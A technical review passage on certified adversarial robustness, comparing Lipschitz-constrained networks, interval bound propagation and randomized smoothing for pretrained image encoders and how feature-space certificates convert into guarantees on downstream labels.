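The product of the layers' norms can be a very loose bound. Suppose one layer doubles the horizontal part of every vector and halves the vertical part, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave every vector unchanged, but their norms multiply to 4. The penalty would be as large for this pair as for one that really stretched perturbations fourfold.

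A small product doesn't guarantee a robust classifier either. Contrastive losses usually compare features by cosine similarity, which ignores their length. Halving the last layer's weights and biases would therefore halve all the features and the product without changing the loss. But it would also halve the distances between features of different classes, so a head would tolerate only half as large a change in the features. The regulariser helps only if it shrinks perturbations of the features more than it shrinks the differences between classes. One has to compare certified radii at the input to find out whether it does.

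It seems to help. In every comparison Qu and colleagues report, their method's average certified radius is more than three times that of adversarial training or RoCL.

Limiting how much an encoder can stretch small differences lowers its accuracy on clean images, because images of different classes can look quite similar and the encoder then has trouble separating them. As Qu and colleagues raised λ, clean accuracy fell, but certified accuracy declined more slowly as perturbations grew. The average certified radius first rose with λ and then fell. If the product were zero, every image would get the same features and therefore the same label, so no perturbation could change it.

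In all their image experiments, Qu and colleagues used one small encoder with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. It has about 550,000 weights, a twentieth as many as a ResNet-18. A much larger encoder would have been hard to certify this way because, by their analysis, the computation CROWN needs grows with the cube of the number of neurons in the widest layer. It is not known whether the regulariser would work on a larger encoder.

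### Building the limit into the layers

A penalty discourages large norms but doesn't rule them out. The alternative is to build every layer so that its norm can't exceed 1. The whole network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which means that it never increases the distance between two inputs. In their survey *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau and colleagues give the certificate for a classifier with Lipschitz constant L:

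R = (highest class score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

The √2 appears because an attacker can lower the top score and raise the runner-up at the same time. If the vector of scores moves by a distance r, both of these scores can change by r/√2, which narrows the gap by √2 · r. With L = 1 and top two scores of 1.2 and 0.7, the certified radius is 0.5/1.41, or about 0.35. This certificate is deterministic and needs only one pass through the network.

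A large gap between scores means little if L is unknown. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 classified a CIFAR-10 image with a gap of 10.2, but the gap fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. For the same image, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

The survey sorts the construction methods by where they impose the limit. Parseval networks impose it through the loss, with a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² that is zero exactly when W is orthogonal and so preserves the length of every vector. The penalty doesn't reach zero in training because training also has to reduce the classification loss. The small excesses in the layers' norms then multiply, so 32 layers with a norm of 1.02 each would give a product of about 1.9.

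Most methods instead compute W from unrestricted parameters θ, using a formula that can only produce permitted matrices. One example is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is always orthogonal. For a two-by-two matrix, it is a rotation whose angle is determined by θ. The limit holds exactly throughout training, but each training step has to evaluate the formula and differentiate through it.

Training can also start from orthogonal matrices and use an update rule that keeps them orthogonal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used this approach in *LipNeXt* to build certified classifiers with one and two billion parameters. Earlier networks of this kind mostly had 32 million or fewer.

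Any matrix with a norm of at most 1 would satisfy the limit, but orthogonal matrices also keep all distances intact. A layer with a norm of 1 could still shrink every direction except the one it stretches most, and after 32 such layers the difference between a cat and a dog might be tiny. ReLU also loses information, since it turns both −3 and −5 into zero. LipNeXt instead takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

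An exact orthogonal update requires a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation. Because the updates in a large network are small, Hu and colleagues approximate the exponential of an update A with the first few terms of its series, such as I + A + A²/2. The small errors accumulate, so at the end of every epoch the algorithm replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

Mixing information between neighbouring pixels was a separate problem. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. It moves a quarter of its channels by one pixel, split equally among four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal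 matrices. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

The table gives percentages for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The perturbation sizes are ℓ2 lengths, and 36/255 is about 0.14. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz-constrained networks.

| Network | Parameters | Perturbation size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
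| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |

Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two perturbation sizes, so no single LipNeXt has both 57.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at size 1. They describe the gains from scale as non-saturating, which is true but generous, because going from one billion to two billion parameters added about one point of certified accuracy at either perturbation size. At 36/255, BRONet came within half a point of the largest LipNeXt with less than a twentieth of the parameters, by training on extra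 images from a generative model. The improvement at size 1 is more impressive, although the only competitor there is a much smaller network.

More training data may be the easier way to improve certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. This is encouraging for pretraining, which can use very large image collections, but Hu and colleagues leave training on large collections of captioned images to future work.

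Rounding is a concern at this scale because the proof assumes exactly orthogonal weights, while Hu and colleagues train in bfloat16, a number format with only two to three significant digits. Brau and colleagues note that whether LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant is valid therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. They also report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the code of an older certifier, GloRo. In one demonstration, GloRo certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at ε = 1.58, even though adversarial examples within that distance were common.

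LipNeXt would in principle be a convenient pretrained encoder, because its features can't move further than the image does. Any radius certified for a new head in feature space would therefore also be valid for the image. But Hu and colleagues report only classifiers, each tested on the dataset it was trained for, and no experiment that reuses the encoder for another task.

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can have correct certificates that are all close to zero, because the limit doesn't force the class scores apart. Developers therefore train with a loss that encourages a gap, for example by subtracting √2 · L · ε from the correct class's score before computing the classification loss, so that this score has to exceed the others by a clear margin. This loss needs labels, so label-free pretraining would need another way to keep different kinds of image apart without stretching distances.

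The closest work to a transfer experiment is CertViT (Gupta and Verma, 2023), which Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) describe in *LIPSHIFT* and compare with their own network. Ordinary attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply the input by itself, so CertViT used a modified attention that has one. Gupta and Verma took transformers pretrained on ImageNet, shrank the norms of their layers and certified them on smaller datasets at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 36/255. Certified accuracy was 33.1% on CIFAR-10, 9.1% on CIFAR-100 and 2.3% on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small images, compared with clean accuracy of 75.1%, 46.2% and 36.3%.

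Menon and colleagues' network, LipShiFT, reached certified accuracies of 63.2%, 34.1% and 28.1% on the same datasets, with slightly lower clean accuracy. They trained it under Lipschitz control from the beginning, without ImageNet pretraining. Their figures may be somewhat too high because at test time they multiply the Lipschitz bound by one minus the dropout rate, a step they justify only empirically. CertViT's low numbers suggest that shrinking the norms after pretraining is too late, but they are weak evidence about an encoder pretrained under the limit, the case that matters here.

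### Training on interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) brings the plain interval bounds described earlier into the training loop. It represents the set of permitted inputs as a box, with a centre c and a half-width r for each value. A linear layer turns this box into a new one:

new centre = W · c + b, new half-width = |W| · r,

where |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. ReLU then replaces any negative end of an interval with zero.

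For example, take an image with just two values, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, and let an attacker change each by up to 0.1. The first layer has two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(0.5x₁ + x₂).

The first neuron's interval is centred at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and has a half-width of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. It runs from −0.1 to 0.5, and ReLU raises the lower end to 0. The second neuron's interval is centred at 0.5 and has a half-width of 0.15, so it runs from 0.35 to 0.65, and ReLU leaves it unchanged.

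Suppose the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score is h₁ − h₂ − 0.1. For the clean image this is −0.4, so the correct class wins. The largest value the intervals allow is 0.5 − 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.05, which is above zero, so IBP can't certify the image. The label is actually safe, because the true difference never exceeds −0.05. IBP overestimates the difference because it combines the largest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.7, with the smallest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.5.

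IBP training puts the bound of 0.05 into the classification loss. The loss for this image is log(1 + e^0.05), or 0.72, compared with 0.51 for the clean image and 0.67 for the worst permitted perturbation. IBP training therefore minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training has no such bound. Lowering the IBP loss moves the clean scores further apart or narrows the intervals, and either change makes robustness easier to prove later.

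Such crude bounds are surprisingly useful for training. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that training with IBP consistently gives better results than training with tighter bounds. They cite Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter bounds create harder optimisation problems.

Their explanation concerns the signs of the weights. Suppose one input reaches one output along two paths through two linear layers, and the weights multiply to 3 on one path and −2.5 on the other. The input's true effect is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, but IBP adds the absolute values and gets 5.5. IBP is exact only if all paths from an input to an output have the same sign. Mao, Müller and colleagues found that IBP training brings networks very close to this state, so the bounds tighten because the network itself changes.

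This restricts the network severely. In a two-layer linear network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined matrix can be chosen freely. For d = 10, that is 19 signs out of 100. Mao, Müller and colleagues see this restriction as an explanation for the lost accuracy. In the CTBENCH results above, the clean accuracy of a certified model that relied partly on IBP was 24 points lower than that of the PGD-trained model at 8/255. The best current methods combine interval bounds with attacks to reduce this loss.

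IBP training prepares a model for certification by deterministic bound propagation. A developer can train with IBP and then certify the model with a much tighter verifier, which might prove that the image in the example is safe.

No published study appears to have used IBP to pretrain an encoder and then certify new heads on other datasets. The standard method is built around class labels. In its background chapter, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (June 2026) still defines IBP as a way to bound differences between class scores, and an encoder without a head has no class scores. The arithmetic would still work on such an encoder, since it gives an interval for every feature as easily as for every score, and a developer could train the encoder to keep those intervals narrow.

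*Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022) has a similar-sounding aim, but it transfers robustness between networks rather than between tasks. It trains a student network to copy a robust teacher's outputs on noisy images, and its certificate comes from randomized smoothing.

### Pretraining on noisy images

Randomized smoothing requires the network to give the same label to most noisy copies of an image. Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing also imposes a Lipschitz limit. If p is the share of noisy copies that get the top label, then perturbing the image by δ changes Φ⁻¹(p) by at most ‖δ‖2/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The noise guarantees this limit for any network, so the encoder can be an ordinary transformer, and pretraining only has to raise p.

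This is still difficult. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28, while the certified radius at p = 0.9 is 0.64. The encoder therefore has to recognise images under noise more than 40 times as long as the largest perturbation the certificate covers. Pretraining on clean images doesn't expose encoders to such noise.

One solution puts a separate denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. Wu and colleagues, in *Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification* (2022), instead train the encoder itself to handle the noise. Their denoising masked autoencoder (DMAE) adds Gaussian noise to every pixel of an image and hides several patches. A transformer encoder turns the visible noisy patches into features, from which a decoder reconstructs the whole original image. Filling in a missing patch requires some grasp of what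 the picture shows, whereas removing noise alone might require little more than averaging nearby pixels.

Wu and colleagues make the decoder small so that reconstruction depends mostly on the encoder. The decoder is needed only for pretraining. For a new task, they fine-tune the encoder as part of a classifier and apply smoothing to that classifier. Pretraining needs no labels, but it does not measure a certified radius. It trains the model to reconstruct inputs accurately under noise, in the expectation that this will make the classifier's predicted labels stable.

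Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, replaced reconstruction with a contrastive loss. Their model, rRCM, borrows its noise levels from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The training algorithm takes a clean image x₀, draws one noise pattern ε and makes two noisy versions at neighbouring levels:

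x₀ + tₙ · ε and x₀ + tₙ₋₁ · ε.

A pixel with value 0.5 and noise value 1.2 becomes 1.10 at noise level 0.5 and 0.98 at level 0.4. The loss pulls the features of the image's two noisy versions together and pushes them away from the features of other images. Other batches match level 0.4 with level 0.3, and so on down to the almost clean image. So features at high noise levels come to resemble those of the clean image, although the algorithm never compares the two directly.

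This loss alone tended to produce trivial features and made training difficult. Lei, Berner and colleagues therefore added an ordinary contrastive loss on cropped and recoloured views of the clean images, which helps the encoder tell images apart. They also gave the encoder the noise level as an extra input.

After pretraining, they add a linear head and fine-tune the whole network with labels, separately for σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The fine-tuning loss rewards correct labels on noisy images, agreement between two noisy copies of the same image, and confident predictions. Training a transformer from scratch with this loss was difficult, while the pretrained one converged smoothly. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the pretraining itself contributes.

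The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, for 500 test images and 99.9% confidence per image. rRCM-B has about 90 million parameters and rRCM-B-Deep about 177 million, while the systems with a diffusion denoiser have about 642 million. SmoothAdv trains on noisy images that an attack has also perturbed.

| Method | Noisy copies | Time per image | ℓ2 radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
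| Plain training with noise | 100,000 | 1 min 20 s | 67.0 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 19.0 |
| SmoothAdv | 100,000 | 1 min 20 s | 67.0 | 56.0 | 43.0 | 27.0 |
| Diffusion denoiser, one step | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 76.2 | 61.0 | 41.4 | 21.2 |
| DensePure (repeated denoising) | 10,000 | 52 min 20 s | 77.8 | 64.6 | 38.4 | 18.4 |
| rRCM-B | 10,000 | 6 s | 76.6 | 62.6 | 45.2 | 27.0 |
| rRCM-B-Deep | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 77.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 |

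The time saving is the best-supported result. With the same number of noisy copies, rRCM-B takes 6 seconds and the one-step denoiser takes almost four minutes, because rRCM needs no separate denoising network. The accuracy gains are large at radius 1.0 and above. At 0.5 and below, rRCM-B-Deep and DensePure differ by less than a percentage point, which is smaller than the sampling error of about two points for 500 test images.

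Each row of this table combines results from more than one classifier. With 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, so the figures at radius 2.0 can only come from the networks fine-tuned for σ = 1. The figures at radius 0 presumably come from σ = 0.25, where the noise reduces accuracy least. A user has to pick one of these networks and accept weaker results at some radii.

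The comparison with the one-step denoiser also depends on the classifier used with it. Carlini, Tramer and colleagues introduced that method in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* and reported 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, well above any figure in the table. Lei, Berner and colleagues reran it with a classifier the same size as rRCM-B and got 61.0%. Matching the sizes is a fair way to compare the methods, but the earlier 71% result means that rRCM didn't set the record at this radius.

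On CIFAR-10, rRCM-B had certified accuracies of 83.6%, 61.4% and 39.2% at radii 0, 0.5 and 1.0, and took 16 seconds per image. The one-step denoiser had 79.8%, 55.0% and 37.4%, and took 52 seconds.

These numbers are far higher than LipNeXt's. On ImageNet at an ℓ2 size of 1, rRCM-B-Deep has 51.2% certified accuracy, compared with 22.4% for the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt. But LipNeXt's certificate has no sampling error and needs one pass through the network instead of 100,000. At a minute and a half per image, smoothing may be too slow for a system that has to certify every image as it arrives.

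The ImageNet experiments don't show how well rRCM's robustness carries over to a new task, since pretraining, fine-tuning and testing all use the same dataset. Fine-tuning also changes the whole encoder, so a user who needs three noise levels has to store three encoders. *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) addresses both problems by pretraining one model on a mixture of noise levels and transferring it to other datasets.

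## How does a bound on features become a guarantee about a label?

A certificate concerns a label, but an encoder f produces only features, so a guarantee for the classifier g(f(x)) can be built in two steps. The first finds the feature-space radius R_F, the distance the feature vector can move before the head g might change its label. The second finds an input radius R such that no perturbation δ with ‖δ‖2 < R moves the features as far as R_F. Any such perturbation therefore leaves the label unchanged.

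This division suits a cloud service where the customer has the head's weights and the provider has the encoder's, because neither side has to reveal its weights. In the service that Qu and colleagues designed, the customer sends an image, receives its features and computes R_F without help. The customer then sends R_F back with the image, and the provider returns R.

### The radius of a linear head

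A linear head gives class j the score w_j · f(x) + b_j. If the features move by Δ, the gap between the predicted class y and class j changes by (w_y − w_j) · Δ, which is at most ‖w_y − w_j‖ · ‖Δ‖. The label is safe while that product stays below the gap, so

R_F = the smallest value, over all other classes j, of (score of y − score of j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖.

R_F is the exact distance from the feature vector to the nearest decision boundary. If the runner-up class trails by 0.6 and the weight difference has norm 2, R_F is 0.6/2 = 0.3, and any smaller change to the features leaves the label the same. The runner-up's boundary isn't always the nearest. A third class that trails by 0.9, with a weight difference of norm 4, would reduce R_F to 0.9/4 = 0.225.

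Heads with hidden layers have no such formula, but users can certify them with CROWN or randomized smoothing by treating the feature vector as if it were an image. Qu and colleagues did this for heads with two hidden layers.

The simplest way to convert R_F to R is to divide by the encoder's Lipschitz constant L. A perturbation of length r moves the features by at most L · r, so R = R_F / L. If five layers each have a spectral norm of 2, the bound on L is 32, and a feature-space radius of 0.3 becomes an input radius of about 0.009. That covers a change to a single pixel value of about two steps on the 0-to-255 scale. If each layer has a norm of 1, the input radius is 0.3, or about 76 steps in a single value.

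The comparison assumes that the head has the same R_F with both encoders. Merely shrinking all the features wouldn't help, because the head's tolerance would shrink with them. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) make a similar argument in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* to show that rescaling an encoder gains nothing.

### A sharper conversion

A Lipschitz constant has to hold between any two inputs, including ones that look nothing like a photograph. A certificate for one image only needs to cover the inputs near it. Qu and colleagues therefore search for R separately for each image:

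1. Guess an input radius r. The first guess is 5, the midpoint of a range from 0 to 10.
2. Run CROWN on the encoder for all perturbations up to length r. For each feature i, this gives a lower limit Lᵢ and an upper limit Uᵢ on its change.
3. Combine these limits into a bound on the movement of the whole feature vector, M(r) = √(Σ max(Lᵢ², Uᵢ²)).
4. If M(r) is below R_F, continue in the upper half of the range. Otherwise, continue in the lower half.
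5. Stop when the range is no wider than 0.001 and return its lower end.

For example, suppose an encoder has two features, R_F is 0.3, and the current guess for the certified radius is 0.1. If CROWN bounds the first feature's change between −0.20 and 0.15, and the second's between −0.10 and 0.18, then M is √(0.20² + 0.18²), or about 0.27. This is below 0.3, so 0.1 is a valid certified radius, and the search tries a larger one.

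A radius r that fails the test may still be safe, because M(r) may overestimate the movement. The answer is valid anyway, since the search only returns a radius that has passed the test, or zero. The search stops after 14 rounds, when the remaining range is about 0.0006 wide. Stopping there makes almost no difference to a radius of 0.3, but it could understate a radius of 0.009 by over 6%.

The provider can also handle images of the wrong size, because standard rescaling is linear and can be added as a first layer, but rescaling changes what the radius means. When Qu and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64 by 64 pixels and certified them with CROWN, the average certified radius rose from 0.138 to 0.303. Most of this increase reflects the larger image rather than better protection, because changing every pixel by the same amount gives a perturbation with twice the ℓ2 length when the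 image has four times as many pixels.

### Where the conversion loses radius

CROWN itself is one source of slack, because the straight lines it draws around each ReLU allow outputs that the network can't produce.

Step 3 loosens the bound further because it assumes that every feature reaches its worst value at once, although different features usually need different perturbations to do so. For example, if an encoder only rotates a two-value image, a perturbation of length 0.1 can move either feature by 0.1, but it always moves the whole feature vector by exactly 0.1. The formula gives √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14.

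The error can grow with the number of features, and Qu and colleagues' encoder has 256. A linear encoder that projects the image onto 256 perpendicular directions without rescaling has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its M(r) would be √256 · r, or 16r. CROWN's limits on each feature are exact for such an encoder, as Qu and colleagues prove for any single linear layer, but the combined bound is 16 times too large. For an R_F of 0.3, the search would return a radius of less than 0.02, while dividing R_F by the Lipschitz constant would give 0.3. Both radii are valid, so a provider could compute both and return the larger one.

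Splitting the classifier also discards information about the direction in which the features move. The certificate has to allow for movement straight towards the nearest decision boundary, even if the perturbation that moves the features furthest pushes them parallel to that boundary. A verifier with the weights of both parts can track the direction from the image to the class scores.

To measure the loss, Qu and colleagues also ran CROWN on the encoder and head together. With an encoder pretrained on Tiny ImageNet, the two-step method's average certified radii were only 10 to 12% smaller than those from this joint run on the three downstream datasets. The error from step 3 was therefore much smaller than a factor of 16 in practice. However, the experiment covers only one small encoder, pretrained with the spectral-norm penalty, and CROWN's radii for the combined network are also only lower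 bounds.

The two steps also work for text, where ℓ2 length is not a sensible measure of the input change. Qu and colleagues instead count how many words an attacker replaces with synonyms, and use an extension of CROWN to bound how far those replacements can move the features. They pretrained a text encoder on one set of film reviews and certified a sentiment classifier on another. The average certified radius was 2.5 words.

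### Smoothing the whole pipeline or only the head

Randomized smoothing can avoid the conversion. If the customer smooths the encoder and the head together, the result is a certified radius in input space. This doesn't require a bound on how far the encoder can stretch a perturbation, so it works even for encoders much too large for CROWN.

The drawback is the number of encoder calls. Certifying one test image with 100,000 noisy copies takes 100,000 calls, or about 73 seconds on Qu and colleagues' server. Training the head also takes more compute, because it should learn from noisy images. With fresh noise in each of 25 training epochs, every training image needs 25 calls.

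The customer can instead smooth only the head, by computing the features once and adding the noise to them. The small head still has to label 100,000 noisy vectors, but the encoder runs only once. This gives a radius in feature space, which the provider converts with the search described above.

| | Whole pipeline | Head alone |
|---|---|---|
| Where the noise goes | Image | Feature vector |
| Calls to the service per training image | 25 | 1 |
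| Calls to the service per test image | 100,000 | 2 |
| Server time per test image | About 73 s | About 1 s |
| Bound on the encoder | Not needed | Needed |

With σ = 0.5 and a top-class probability of 0.9, both procedures give a radius of 0.64. This is already the input radius for the whole pipeline, but for the head alone it is a feature-space radius, and dividing it by a Lipschitz bound of 32 gives an input radius of 0.02. But features and pixel values have different scales, so the same σ can be mild for one procedure and severe for the other. Qu and colleagues therefore tried five values of σ for each procedure and kept the one with the largest average certified radius.

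The time saving depends on the encoder's size. The time an ordinary encoder call takes grows in proportion to the number of weights, while CROWN's running time grows faster. For a large encoder, the conversion could take longer than 100,000 calls or fail to finish.

Zeng and colleagues chose a point between these two. They add the noise partway through the network and build all the earlier layers to preserve distances exactly. Those layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a radius certified at that point is also valid for the image, with no search. On CIFAR-10, this cut certification time from about 12 seconds per image to about 8, and performance fell by 1.5 to 6%, depending on σ. The saving is modest because every noisy copy still has to pass through the rest of a ResNet-18. (One can also smooth the encoder's output itself, as Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) do in *Feature-Space Smoothing*,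 which yields a bound on cosine similarity rather than distance.)

### A bound on the average loss

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, studied linear probing, in which the user trains a linear head and leaves the encoder unchanged. They proved a limit on how much an attack can raise the expected loss. For the usual classification loss, it is

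expected loss under attack − expected clean loss ≤ 2 · w · A + C · √( ln(2/ρ) / (2n) ).

Here w is the length of the longest row of the head's weight matrix. A, which measures the encoder's sensitivity, is the average over n images of the furthest that any perturbation within ε can move each image's features. The factor 2 appears because changing every class score by at most t changes the loss by at most 2t.

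The last term allows for the chance that the n images are unrepresentative. C is an upper limit on the loss, and the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − ρ. With C = 10, n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.05, this term is about 0.14.

The theorem applies however the encoder was pretrained, and any norm can define the permitted perturbations. It requires a linear head, a bounded loss that can't change too abruptly with the scores, and images drawn independently from the distribution of interest. The proof also requires the network to be fixed before the images are drawn, so the head's own training images can't be used.

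Nern and colleagues tested the inequality on a wide residual network adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, with a linear head for CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. With w = 4.4 and A = 0.98, the first term is 8.6, while PGD raised the average loss by only 0.74. The clean loss was 0.82, so the theorem's bound on the loss under attack is about 9.4, even without the sampling term. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so the bound holds but guarantees nothing useful about this classifier.

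Unlike a certified radius, even a tight bound on expected loss wouldn't guarantee that a particular image's predicted label stays the same under attack. An average increase of 0.1 could mean that every image's loss rises by 0.1, or that one image's loss in a hundred rises by 10 and the rest don't change. A wrong label implies a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, so an expected loss of 0.2 under attack would mean that at most 29% of images are misclassified, but it wouldn't identify them.

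Unlike a radius, the loss also depends on the scale of the head's weights. In a linear head without biases, halving all the weights halves the first term of the bound but leaves every label and radius unchanged. Nern and colleagues found that penalising large weights reduced w from 4.4 to 2.1 and the increase in loss from 0.74 to 0.46. Some of that improvement may come only from rescaling the weights.

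Similar theorems link the downstream loss to the contrastive loss. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) bounds the expected loss under attack by the clean loss plus a term that grows with the adversarial contrastive loss. The bound holds if the head's loss can't change too abruptly as the features change. *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023) has a related result. These theorems help explain why adversarial contrastive learning works without labels, but they too are about average loss.

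### The same idea for one image

Nern and colleagues' second theorem applies to individual images. If no perturbation within ε can move an image's features further than R_F, which the formula for a linear head gives, then no such perturbation can change its label. This is the two-step certificate with the perturbation size chosen in advance.

The figures below are percentages of test images for linear heads on two adversarially trained encoders. The ℓ∞ limit is 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder. Intel Image contains landscape and street photographs in six classes.

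| Pretraining data | Downstream data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Images meeting the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9 | 42.2 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5 | 56.8 | 26.3 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92 | 16 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2 | 85.3 | 56.2 |

Every image that met the condition also withstood the attack, but so did many others. On CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-100 encoder's robust accuracy was three times the share of images that met the condition.

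Nern and colleagues used PGD to estimate how far the features can move, so the last column is not certified accuracy. A proof would need an upper bound on that movement, from CROWN or a Lipschitz constant, and using one could only lower these percentages. The large gap on CIFAR-10 must come from ignoring the direction of movement, from PGD missing successful attacks, or from both. Loose bound propagation can't explain the gap, because no bound propagation was used.

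Measuring the sensitivity A requires no labels, so a provider can do it before anyone has chosen a task. But A can vary widely between datasets. The ImageNet encoder's sensitivity was 1.27 on ImageNet, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, where robust accuracy was zero. Nern and colleagues attribute this to the shift from ImageNet photographs to tiny images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels. A provider's measurements on the pretraining data are therefore a poor guide to sensitivity on an unfamiliar dataset.

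Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, use the same condition for speech encoders whose heads take a weighted mixture of all the layers as input. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so after rescaling, the mixture can't move further than the layer that moves most. Making every layer stable therefore keeps any mixture used in a later task stable. They also measure the movement with attacks, so their method improves robust accuracy but doesn't certify any recording.

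### Transfer for graph encoders

*Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) proves a transfer theorem for encoders of graphs, such as citation networks. The attacker adds up to k false edges to a node or graph. The defence is a form of randomized smoothing that makes random copies of the graph and deletes each edge in a copy with probability β, which usually removes the false edges along with most of the real ones.

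Contrastive pretraining uses no labels, so Lin and colleagues define robustness through similarity. An encoder is robust at a node if the attacked node still resembles examples of its own hidden class more than examples of any other class. Their certificate requires the node's probability of matching its own class to exceed its probability of matching any other class by more than 2Δ, where Δ is at least 1 − βᵏ. By the transfer theorem, a downstream classifier will then still give the attacked node the correct label.

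This conclusion assumes that the hidden classes of pretraining match the classes of the later task. A head that gave every node the same label would violate that assumption. Qu and colleagues' conversion doesn't need it, because it starts from the radius of the actual head.

In practice, Lin and colleagues don't rely on the transfer theorem for their certificates either. They pass 200 randomly thinned copies of the graph through the encoder and the head and count the downstream labels, which amounts to smoothing the whole pipeline. On OGB-arxiv, a large citation network, they certified that 43.96% of test nodes would still be classified correctly with up to ten added edges. In their separate attack tests, accuracy on the unattacked graph was 65.2%.

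Certifying ten edges requires deleting a very large share of the edges. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so Δ must be below one half, which requires β to exceed 0.93. The classifier withstands false edges largely because so few edges remain in its input, and its predictions must depend mostly on the information attached to each node.

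## How large are the downstream certified radii after each kind of pretraining?

Only one study seems to have compared the three methods directly. On ten-class tasks, certified pretraining gave average certified radii of 0.09 to 0.29 in the ℓ2 norm, while adversarial training and adversarial contrastive learning gave 0.01 to 0.04. But an ordinary encoder without robust pretraining comes close to the higher figures if the user smooths the whole pipeline, so most of the gap depends on the choice of certificate.

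### One small encoder, pretrained in six ways

Qu and colleagues ran the comparison in 2023 with their small encoder of about 550,000 weights, on images of 32 by 32 pixels. They pretrained it on either the 100,000 labelled training images of Tiny-ImageNet or the 100,000 unlabelled images of STL-10. They then froze the encoder and trained a head with two hidden layers on each new dataset.

With labels, the pretraining methods compared were ordinary supervised training, adversarial training, and supervised training with the spectral-norm penalty. Without labels, they were MoCo (a contrastive method), RoCL, and MoCo with the penalty. Each head was certified with CROWN or with smoothing (100,000 noisy feature vectors per image), and the feature-space radius was converted into an input radius.

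The table gives average certified radii (ACRs) in ℓ2 after pretraining on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Pretraining | CIFAR-10, CROWN | CIFAR-10, smoothed head | SVHN, CROWN | SVHN, smoothed head | STL-10, CROWN | STL-10, smoothed head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| RoCL | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| MoCo with penalty | 0.138 | 0.171 | 0.258 | 0.275 | 0.090 | 0.143 |
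| Supervised | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| Adversarial training | 0.035 | 0.041 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Supervised with penalty | 0.174 | 0.172 | 0.268 | 0.292 | 0.100 | 0.114 |

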